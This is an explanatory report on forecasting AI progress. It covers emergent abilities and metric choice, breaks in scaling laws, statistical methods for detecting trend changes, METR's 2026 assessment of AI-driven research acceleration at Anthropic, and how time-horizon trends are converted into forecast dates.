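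Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only when every token is right, raising the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 70% raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.1% to about 3%, which is barely visible on a chart. Raising it from 80% to 95% per token raises the chance of a correct answer from 11% to 60%. Steady improvement in the ability can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), when the researchers used metrics that give partial credit for addition, they found gradual and predictable progress.

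Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six tasks that seemed emergent, they found that the loss was already improving while the scores were still near chance, but they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would jump. Scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label rather than get a long answer exactly right.

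*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests more directly whether jumps in performance come from the choice of metric. It rescores MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using the probability the model gave to the correct choice, which can vary smoothly. Performance still began to rise only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not all. One kind of jump that remains appears when training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

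Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the arithmetic examples, and their argument is useful to forecasters because it shows where to look for earlier signs. But to use those signs, forecasters need the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get, and some idea of how high those probabilities must be. For people who need the whole sum to be correct, the leap is also real even if the underlying progress was smooth.

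### Breaks beyond the data

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that can bend. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as data or compute, and y is the error. The constant a is the floor on the error, c₀ sets the slope before the break, c₁ is the change in slope, d is where the break occurs, and f is small if the break is sharp. This formula gave the best extrapolations on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks in a benchmark against four simpler formulas.

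It still can't detect a break well beyond the data. In an invented case with c₁ = 2 and f = 0.1, the last factor in the formula is 0.9998 when x is half of d, so the curve differs from one that never breaks by only 0.02%, which is too little for any realistic experiment to detect. When x is twice d, the factor is 0.25, and the error above the floor is a quarter of what the old trend would give.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small transformers on four-digit addition. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only once they had results from models trained on at least 720. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that a forecaster should report a range of possible curves rather than a single best fit.

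### How well loss predicts individual tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend. Small differences in method also changed the results. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used more answer choices and differed in other details.

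Some of these failures may matter less for frontier models. Lourie and colleagues note that one test showed no trend only because the models were too similar in loss, and many of the models they used had a billion parameters or fewer. Forecasters who follow the frontier over several years can compare models across a much wider range of losses.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. A neural network trained to forecast how accuracy develops on 66 tasks had an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula. Even 3.6 points is fairly small, but it need not conflict with the 39%, because a formula can have a small average error while getting the shape of a trend wrong, especially on tasks where scores hardly change.

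Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews research finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. This suggests that the transformer's advantage is that it reaches a low loss, not that it gets more ability from a given loss. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same compute on different data can differ in task performance. Developers can hold the data fixed when comparing their own training runs, but outsiders cannot do this when comparing models released years apart.

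### What an outsider could see from 2017 to 2020

Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a translation system. It set records for translating English into German and French, and also parsed English sentences well. An outsider would have seen a better translation method that was also faster to train, in a field where new architectures regularly set records. The power laws that Hestness and colleagues published that December did not involve transformers.

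The first sign of wider use came in June 2018, when OpenAI trained a transformer, later known as GPT-1, to predict the text of books. After further training on labelled examples for each task, it set records on 9 of 12 benchmarks. That October, Google's BERT, another transformer, set records on 11 tasks. Both models still needed extra training for each task, but researchers no longer had to design a new network each time.

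GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. It set records on seven of eight text-prediction datasets without being trained on them. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions, although mostly badly. OpenAI released the model in stages during 2019, so outsiders could eventually test it.

Kaplan and colleagues published their laws in January 2020. On 28 May, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Users could now specify a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI reported results on 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, and the average rose smoothly with model size. In three years, the number of tasks had grown from three to dozens, and adapting the model to each one took a prompt rather than further training.

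The benchmark results were uneven, however. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers, who had bet most on scale, suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. They gave up on scale too early in this case, since Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, performed well above chance after training with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

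### Who bet on scale, and who doubted it

Long before the transformer, some people expected AI progress to follow computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the 1970s onwards that weak hardware was the main thing holding AI back. According to Gwern's essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, such early projections indicated that computing power for tiny, insect-level prototypes would become cheap enough in the 2010s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also reasoned partly from the growth of computing power. By the end of 2011 he had published a distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028.

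These arguments were about when the hardware would be ready, so they applied equally to any method that could use it. They gave people a reason to watch for something around 2020, but not to choose the transformer over other methods.

OpenAI made the clearest bet on the transformer, although not a very expensive one. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post written after GPT-3 appeared, cites an estimate of $5 million for the model's compute and adds a guess of $10 million for labour. It compares this with the roughly $100 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent on research and capital investment, and argues that they could easily afford a model 100 times larger. Because the cost was low, OpenAI did not need to be very confident to try.

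*The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), an essay by the writer known as Gwern, made the boldest public claim. It bears the same date as the GPT-3 paper and holds that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale, so networks will gain new abilities as compute grows. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalled that most people had considered GPT-3 a disappointment, a huge expense for moderate gains on benchmarks. That recollection comes from a believer in the hypothesis, but the benchmark results make the reaction understandable.

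*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* makes a more careful case for doubt. Its author lists the steps in the enthusiasts' argument, beginning with the claim that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. The author expected future models to produce text that sounds more like abstract reasoning, but not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. The author thought they might one day become components of an AGI.

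This doubter attacked the weakest part of the argument, the step from loss to ability. The specific prediction now looks much too pessimistic, since agents can complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. But some of that progress came from adding reinforcement learning and tools to language models, and the post was about what larger language models would achieve. It is therefore unclear how wrong the doubter would have been if developers had only increased pre-training.

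*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* shows that precise forecasts were hard even for someone who accepted the trend. It fits GPT-3's benchmark scores against its loss, then uses Kaplan and colleagues' formula to project the loss of larger models. Following that formula, it describes GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens as more than was efficient, but Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated that they were far too few.

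### Other promising signals

With hindsight it is easy to pick out the transformer from everything else that impressed people at the time. Several other systems also seemed to promise general ability:

- IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then tried to turn it into a medical adviser, with disappointing results.
- DeepMind's Atari system of 2015 used one network design for 49 video games, although it had to learn each game separately.
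- AlphaZero taught itself go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in 2017, starting from the rules.
- OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019.
- Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, manipulated a Rubik's cube in October 2019, but OpenAI later closed its robotics team.

In December 2017, AlphaZero was arguably a better candidate than the transformer for an architecture that improves across tasks. It had surpassed the best human players at three games with one algorithm, while the transformer had outperformed other programs at translation. Smooth scaling would not have singled out the transformer, because LSTMs also scaled smoothly, and Caballero and colleagues later found that AlphaZero's performance at Connect Four follows a predictable curve too.

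A better criterion was how much a system needed to take on a new task. AlphaZero needed an exact simulator and a clear definition of winning for every new game, and most useful work has neither. GPT-2 and GPT-3 needed only text. An observer could have applied this criterion in 2019 and favoured the transformer, but would also have dismissed reinforcement learning, which became central to language models a few years later.

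### How much each observation should have counted

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose one hypothesis in 2017 is that larger transformers will keep improving on most language tasks without a new design for each task, and the alternative is that progress will soon stall or move to another method. We multiply the odds on the first hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of each new observation.

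The ratios below are rough judgements. The 2017 results get low ratios because records on a few tasks were common and Hestness and colleagues did not study transformers. GPT-1 and BERT get higher ratios because they succeeded on a wider range of tasks. GPT-2 did many tasks but most of them badly, and Kaplan and colleagues measured only loss. GPT-3 gets the highest ratio because it was a hundredfold increase in size that could easily have failed. The calculation starts from a probability of 5%.

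| Date | Observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability if observations are independent | Probability if they overlap heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer sets translation records | 1.5 | 7% | 6% |
| December 2017 | Power laws in four fields | 1.5 | 11% | 7% |
| 2018 | GPT-1 and BERT set records on many tasks | 3 | 26% | 12% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 attempts tasks without special training | 2 | 42% | 16% |
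| January 2020 | Smooth loss laws for transformers | 2 | 59% | 21% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 learns tasks from a few examples | 4 | 85% | 35% |

The last column shows the square root of each ratio, because the observations were not independent. GPT-1, GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 all came wholly or partly from OpenAI, which also chose what to publish. Someone who had already seen GPT-2 would also have found much of what GPT-3 showed less surprising. The correct adjustment is unknown, but it determines whether the hypothesis should have seemed very likely in mid-2020 or somewhat less likely than not.

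A crude check is to count the transformer and the five rivals above as six promising signals. One of the six spread across most language tasks, a rate of 17%, which is between the two estimates for 2018. The list is not a random sample, so the agreement is weak evidence, but it suggests that anyone confident by 2018 was either lucky or knew something that outsiders did not.

By mid-2020 the evidence was strong enough to take the hypothesis seriously, and arguably to justify spending $1 billion on a larger model. It was much less useful for predicting dates. Someone certain that scale would work still had to estimate how much scale a given ability required, and the GPT-3 and LaMDA thresholds for the same arithmetic problems differed by a factor of about five.

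## How to tell a change in trend from noise

Pre-training loss did not signal the acceleration in 2024, so forecasters had to look for it in the scores of finished models. These scores are noisy, so three models in a row scoring above the trend could mean either that progress has sped up or that the developers were lucky. Forecasters want to tell which from only the first few scores after a possible change.

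### Fitting a line that can bend

Statisticians usually look for such a change with segmented regression, which fits a line that may change slope:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t is time and τ is the date of the break. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b until the break and b + c after it, and the acceleration factor is (b + c)/b. Someone who knows the date of the break can find a, b and c by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. Usually nobody knows the date, so the software tries many dates, fits the line for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum.

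This formula lets the slope change at τ but doesn't let the index jump. Adding a term that switches on at τ would allow both. A year later, the index would be 7 points above the old trend after either a one-time gain of 7 points from an exceptional generation of models or a lasting rise in pace of 7 points a year. The gap would keep widening after that only if the pace had risen.

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the software can set c to zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty for each adjustable number:

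BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared misses and k is the number of adjustable values. The fit with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two adjustable values, c and τ. With 17 record-setting models, this adds a penalty of 2 × ln(17), or 5.7, and the bend must reduce RSS by 28% to offset it. With 100 record-setting models, a 9% reduction is enough.

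The penalty only partly corrects for searching for the date. Even if the underlying trend is straight, noise will make some date look like a bend, and the search will pick that date. If a forecaster tested ten dates, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring dates share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%.

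One remedy is to simulate many series with the same noise but no break, run the whole search on each, and accept a break in the real data only if it improves the fit more than the breaks found in 95% of the simulated series do. This works only if the simulation includes every choice the forecaster made after seeing the data. Trying four benchmarks and three starting years before finding a bend, for example, makes the search much wider than the one the software ran.

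### How soon a change becomes visible

Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year and starts to rise by 15, a change roughly the size of the 2024 break. After three months, the new trend is only 1.75 points above the old one. If individual scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, about one in five models on the old trend would score at least that far above it by luck, so the first record score after the break is almost no evidence that the trend has changed.

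If a new record arrives every three months and the old trend is known exactly, a line fitted to the first year's four records would estimate the new pace to within about 7 points a year either way (a 95% interval). A forecaster who estimated 15 points a year could then put the acceleration factor anywhere between 1.0 and 2.8. After two years and eight records, the range would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.2. If the forecaster also assumes that the trend bent without jumping, the new line must start where the old one ended, and the margin after one year falls to about 3 points a year. But if the trend did jump upward, that assumption would make the estimated pace too high.

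Forecasters who repeat their analysis whenever a new model appears also give chance another opportunity each time. Sequential detection deals with this. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers have long used to notice when a production line drifts out of adjustment. After each new score, the forecaster updates a running sum S:

new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

Here z is how far the score lies above the old trend, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary luck, often set to half the shift the forecaster wants to detect. An alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h. The table uses k = 0.5 and the same invented index to compare two cases. In the first, the pace rises to 15 points a year and the scores fall exactly on the new trend. In the second, the trend is unchanged, but one lucky model scores 5 points above it.

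| Months | Points above old trend, real break | Running sum | Points above old trend, lucky model | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.25 | 3.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 7 | 6.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 3, the real break sets off the alarm after nine months and the lucky model never does. With a threshold of 1, the lucky model would have set it off at once. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. The next table gives the averages when a break puts every later score one standard deviation above the old trend, calculated with a standard approximation.

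| Threshold h | Scores between false alarms | Scores needed to detect the break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms about three times rarer and adds two scores to the delay. That added delay is negligible in factories, where measurements arrive every few minutes, but the AI frontier has produced only about four record scores a year, so waiting for two more takes six months. Even at the lowest threshold, the average delay is about a year, and a forecaster who watched ten independent series would still get about one false alarm a year.

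The averages also assume that errors are independent and that a typical score is as likely to fall below the trend as above it. Neither assumption quite holds for AI records, because successive models from one company share its strengths, and a model that sets a record is more likely than others to have been lucky.

### Testing a detector on simulated breaks

In their work on the capability scale behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues tested how well segmented regression would detect a real acceleration. They simulated a series of models whose ability suddenly began growing faster, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, and calculated the scores the models would get. The detector used only these scores to estimate each model's ability. It then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it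 by a chosen factor.

With moderate noise, the detector detected a doubling of pace across all models within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, and a fourfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

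Two to three months is much quicker than the hand calculation above implies, partly because this detector sounds an alarm whenever the ratio of slopes is high enough, even if the ratio is very uncertain. It therefore raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated series with no acceleration, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend using it for monitoring and investigating further when it sounds an alarm, and suggest that methods from sequential testing might do better.

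Bayes' rule shows how much such an alarm should change a forecaster's estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has just doubled, and assumes that the detector would catch a real doubling 90% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the pace would have doubled in 200, producing 180 alarms. The other 800 would produce 304 false alarms, a rate of 38%. Since 180 of the 484 alarms would be genuine, an alarm should raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to 37%.

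| False-alarm rate | Probability of a doubling after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

Getting no alarm is more informative here than getting one, since it lowers the probability of a real doubling from 20% to about 4%. This assumes that the detector catches 90% of real doublings. If it caught only half, the probability after no alarm would be 17%.

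A second alarm from an independent series would raise the probability that the trend has changed from 37% to 58%. But capability series are rarely independent, because they cover many of the same models and often use similar tasks.

### The 2024 break

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, an acceleration factor of 1.95. That is just below the threshold of 2 they had set, so it did not count as an alarm. They cite supporting evidence from time horizons, whose doubling time seemed to shorten from seven months to four during 2024, a factor of 1.75.

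All the models that set records after October 2024 were reasoning models, and the group considers their rise the likely cause. Extending the old trend from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date to make the extrapolation perform as badly as possible, because the first reasoning model appeared that month.

The fitted break comes about five months before that model, which looks odd if reasoning models caused it. This may be because the fitted line can bend but not jump. If reasoning models brought a jump in ability as well as a faster pace, the line has to steepen early to reach the higher scores. An estimated break date can therefore be months away from its cause, and a forecaster who looks for causes only in that month may find the wrong one.

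### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted scores not yet used to fit them. One was a straight line. Two allowed a sudden change: a line with at most one bend, included only if it improved the BIC, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five accelerated smoothly. The mildest accelerated only logarithmically, while the most extreme, the hyperbola y = a + b/(t₀ − t), goes to infinity at the date t₀.

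Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, recorded its errors on later models, added one observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than fit alone, because a curve that bends to follow noise will predict badly. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the next six months. The broad conclusions stayed the same when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, such as using only the companies' main numbered releases, or filling in the days between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

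Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics tests. Across these three, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The fourth series came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. A single straight line predicted this series best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

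The result is stronger evidence than one alarm from a noisy detector, because it rests on predictions and held up under different treatments of the data. But fitting the winning pair of lines required a label for each model, and when researchers chose the labels, they already knew that reasoning models had done well. The three series that accelerated also consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

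The comparison also could not determine the shape of growth, because several accelerating curves predicted each of the three series about equally well. Epoch AI tested how secure the winning curve's lead was by removing one observation at a time (or a block of days) and keeping every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials.

Suppose the invented index rises by 8 points a year for two years and by 15 points a year for the next two. The quadratic curve that best fits these four years stays within 1.3 points of this bent line, a gap smaller than the scatter of a single score. If both are extended, the quadratic is 2.8 points higher after six months, 5.6 after a year and 13.6 after two years. A test of forecasts six months ahead can therefore barely distinguish a single change to a new steady pace from progress that keeps getting faster.

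More data would help if the measures were reliable at the top of their range. In early 2026, METR's time horizons seemed to rise faster again. But METR was running out of hard tasks, so the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best-documented claim of a more recent break concerns a single company. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses, and interviewed about 15 people. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings at length. (RSI is recursive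 self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors.)

METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, and found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress was "around twice" as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but it added that a true factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

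The wider range makes sense, because a statistical interval covers scatter in the scores but not doubts about the analysis. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that the estimate varied by more than its interval when METR tried other methods. The choice of baseline is an obvious source of variation, since METR cautions that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace is a quarter faster than the one METR measured, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.5 without any change in the recent data.

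The result also depended on models the public had not seen. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in its system card (the document a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. METR also used an unreleased model from 2022.

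The unreleased models help to separate a single jump from a change of pace. With only the released models, thezvi argues, someone could reasonably have described one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but the unreleased models make that description hard to defend. However, if analysts date an unreleased model by the end of its training and older models by their release, the newest scores appear too early on the chart and the recent line is too steep. The comparison is fair only if they date all the models the same way.

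METR's figure provides little evidence about other developers. A company catching up with its rivals can speed up while the industry's frontier advances at the same rate as before. The industry can also appear to accelerate when no company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. The total sped up because Anthropic's share of it grew. The same could happen to a capability index if a faster-improving company takes the lead from a slower one.

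Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

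Anthropic's earlier publications give little reason to suspect that it wanted its progress to look fast, although its upcoming sale of shares to the public might have given it a motive. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

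### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Scores alone cannot establish why progress sped up. Training compute was still growing, but METR is confident that it was not growing faster than before, which rules out the simplest explanation. METR thinks most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and Infobae gives its best estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

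The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. At the ends of METR's statistical interval, the same calculation gives factors of 1.4 and 2.4.

That range matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company came to declare this threshold met. In a stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it based that conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements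 can be true. The declaration is partly a forecast, so it should not count as separate confirmation of METR's measurement. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

The timing fits AI being the main cause of the faster pace today better than it fits AI having caused the original break. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means doing most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision. The faster pace began in October 2025, when the share was presumably tiny. However, AI can speed up work a lot without leading any of it, and METR was told that assistance is still the main way AI speeds up the work. Even so, METR believes other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

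80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a reason to favour AI as the cause of the continued acceleration. It argues that a hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This is persuasive for a single breakthrough, which would raise scores once without changing the pace afterwards, but weaker for hiring, because new staff keep working after they arrive. METR examined headcount, but readers cannot see most of the reasoning behind its 80% figure.

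METR was initially sceptical of a large acceleration, because research usually yields less as it continues and Anthropic's progress depends on scaling compute. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to outweigh both. AI labour is an obvious candidate, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model. Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept an acceleration by a factor of about two, although they continued to disagree.

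Employees report far larger effects. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. The two figures can still be compatible. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, including the time spent waiting for experiments, all the work together would go about twice as fast.

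### Whether a faster pace will last

Some changes in trend last. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, as deep learning spread. The faster growth continued for more than a decade. They also identified a group of larger models that appeared around late 2015 and needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as others. This looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting change in growth rate, but someone who fitted one line through both groups could easily have mistaken it for faster growth.

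Knowing the cause of a change in trend helps a forecaster judge how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. For example, suppose the compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year while total compute grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share would rise from 5% to 78% in three years, and after that it could grow little faster than the total.

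An acceleration caused by AI doing research could behave very differently, because each better model might speed up work on the next. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress within twelve months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, since its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Continued progress would not prove that each model was speeding up work on the next, because AI that doubled the pace of research once and then gave no further speedup would also produce a steady, faster trend.

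A company can also change its pace deliberately. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment work. He also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the delay. If the delay is real, and a year's worth of gains arrives six weeks later because of it, the measured acceleration factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7, even if the research had not become harder.

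## How a trend is turned into a date

The simplest way to forecast when a capability will arrive is to choose a score that represents it and extend the current trend to that score. For time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially, this takes one short formula. Forecasters who also account for limits on computing power, or for AI's own contribution to research, build larger models. In some of these, changing one assumption moves the date by decades.

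### The crossing formula

Let H₀ be the time horizon at date t₀, and let D be the doubling time. If D stays constant, the horizon at a later date t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

Setting this equal to the required horizon H* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the date on which the trend crosses it:

t* = t₀ + D × log₂(H*/H₀)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target task length to the current horizon. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A person works about 167 hours in a month, so a month-long task is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

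In January 2026, METR published three doubling times, which differ because they cover different periods.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Month-long task | Year-long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The forecast depends heavily on the period chosen to measure the trend. Someone who uses a doubling time of 89 days assumes that the pace since 2024 will last, and someone who uses 196 days assumes that it will fall back to the average since 2019. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle figure and no interval for the shortest. All three figures predate the correction that lowered recent horizons, so the two recent doubling times should be slightly longer.

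The first date in the table is weeks away. Naam cites Todd's estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, horizons have doubled about every five or six months since February, which is closer to the slowest trend than to the fastest. But Todd derived the figure from Anthropic's capability index, not from tests on tasks of that length.

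Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, chose a month as their threshold for two reasons. An AI that outperformed most experts who had a month to work could write large applications and make scientific discoveries. A month is also about when new employees start to be useful, so such an AI might be able to learn its way around a company. They extended METR's original trend and arrived at mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. (The paper's introduction ends the interval in mid-2031 and its discussion in mid-2030.)

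The choice of starting point affects the date. The best model in their data, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes when it came out in April 2025. Starting from o3 and using their doubling time of 207 days, the formula gives December 2028, about six months before their central estimate. The dates probably differ because they extended the fitted trend line, and o3 lay well above it. Starting from the latest record, as in the table above, treats any luck in that record as permanent progress.

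The same reasoning works for an index that rises in a straight line, but the forecaster divides the remaining points by the points gained per year. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and extended this to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. They convert that to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because their conversion formula turns a score of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, or 11 such weeks. The gap between 11 and 17 weeks is small on this scale, where an extra 0.1 points lengthens the horizon by 45%. In working time, 1,900 hours is nearly a year, so the result agrees with the 131-day trend, which reaches a work-year in September 2028. This is only weak confirmation, because the conversion comes from METR's own horizons.

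### Which error matters most

All three inputs to the formula are uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. The next table shows how far apart the resulting dates are. The starting horizon is 12 hours and the doubling time is 131 days unless a row gives a different value.

| Uncertain input | Spread in date, month-long task | Spread in date, year-long task |
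|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, 5 to 66 hours | 16 months | 16 months |
| Doubling time, 89 to 196 days | 13 months | 26 months |

An error in the starting horizon shifts every later date by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time shifts the date further with each doubling. The starting horizon matters more for tasks shorter than about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, and the doubling time matters more for longer tasks.

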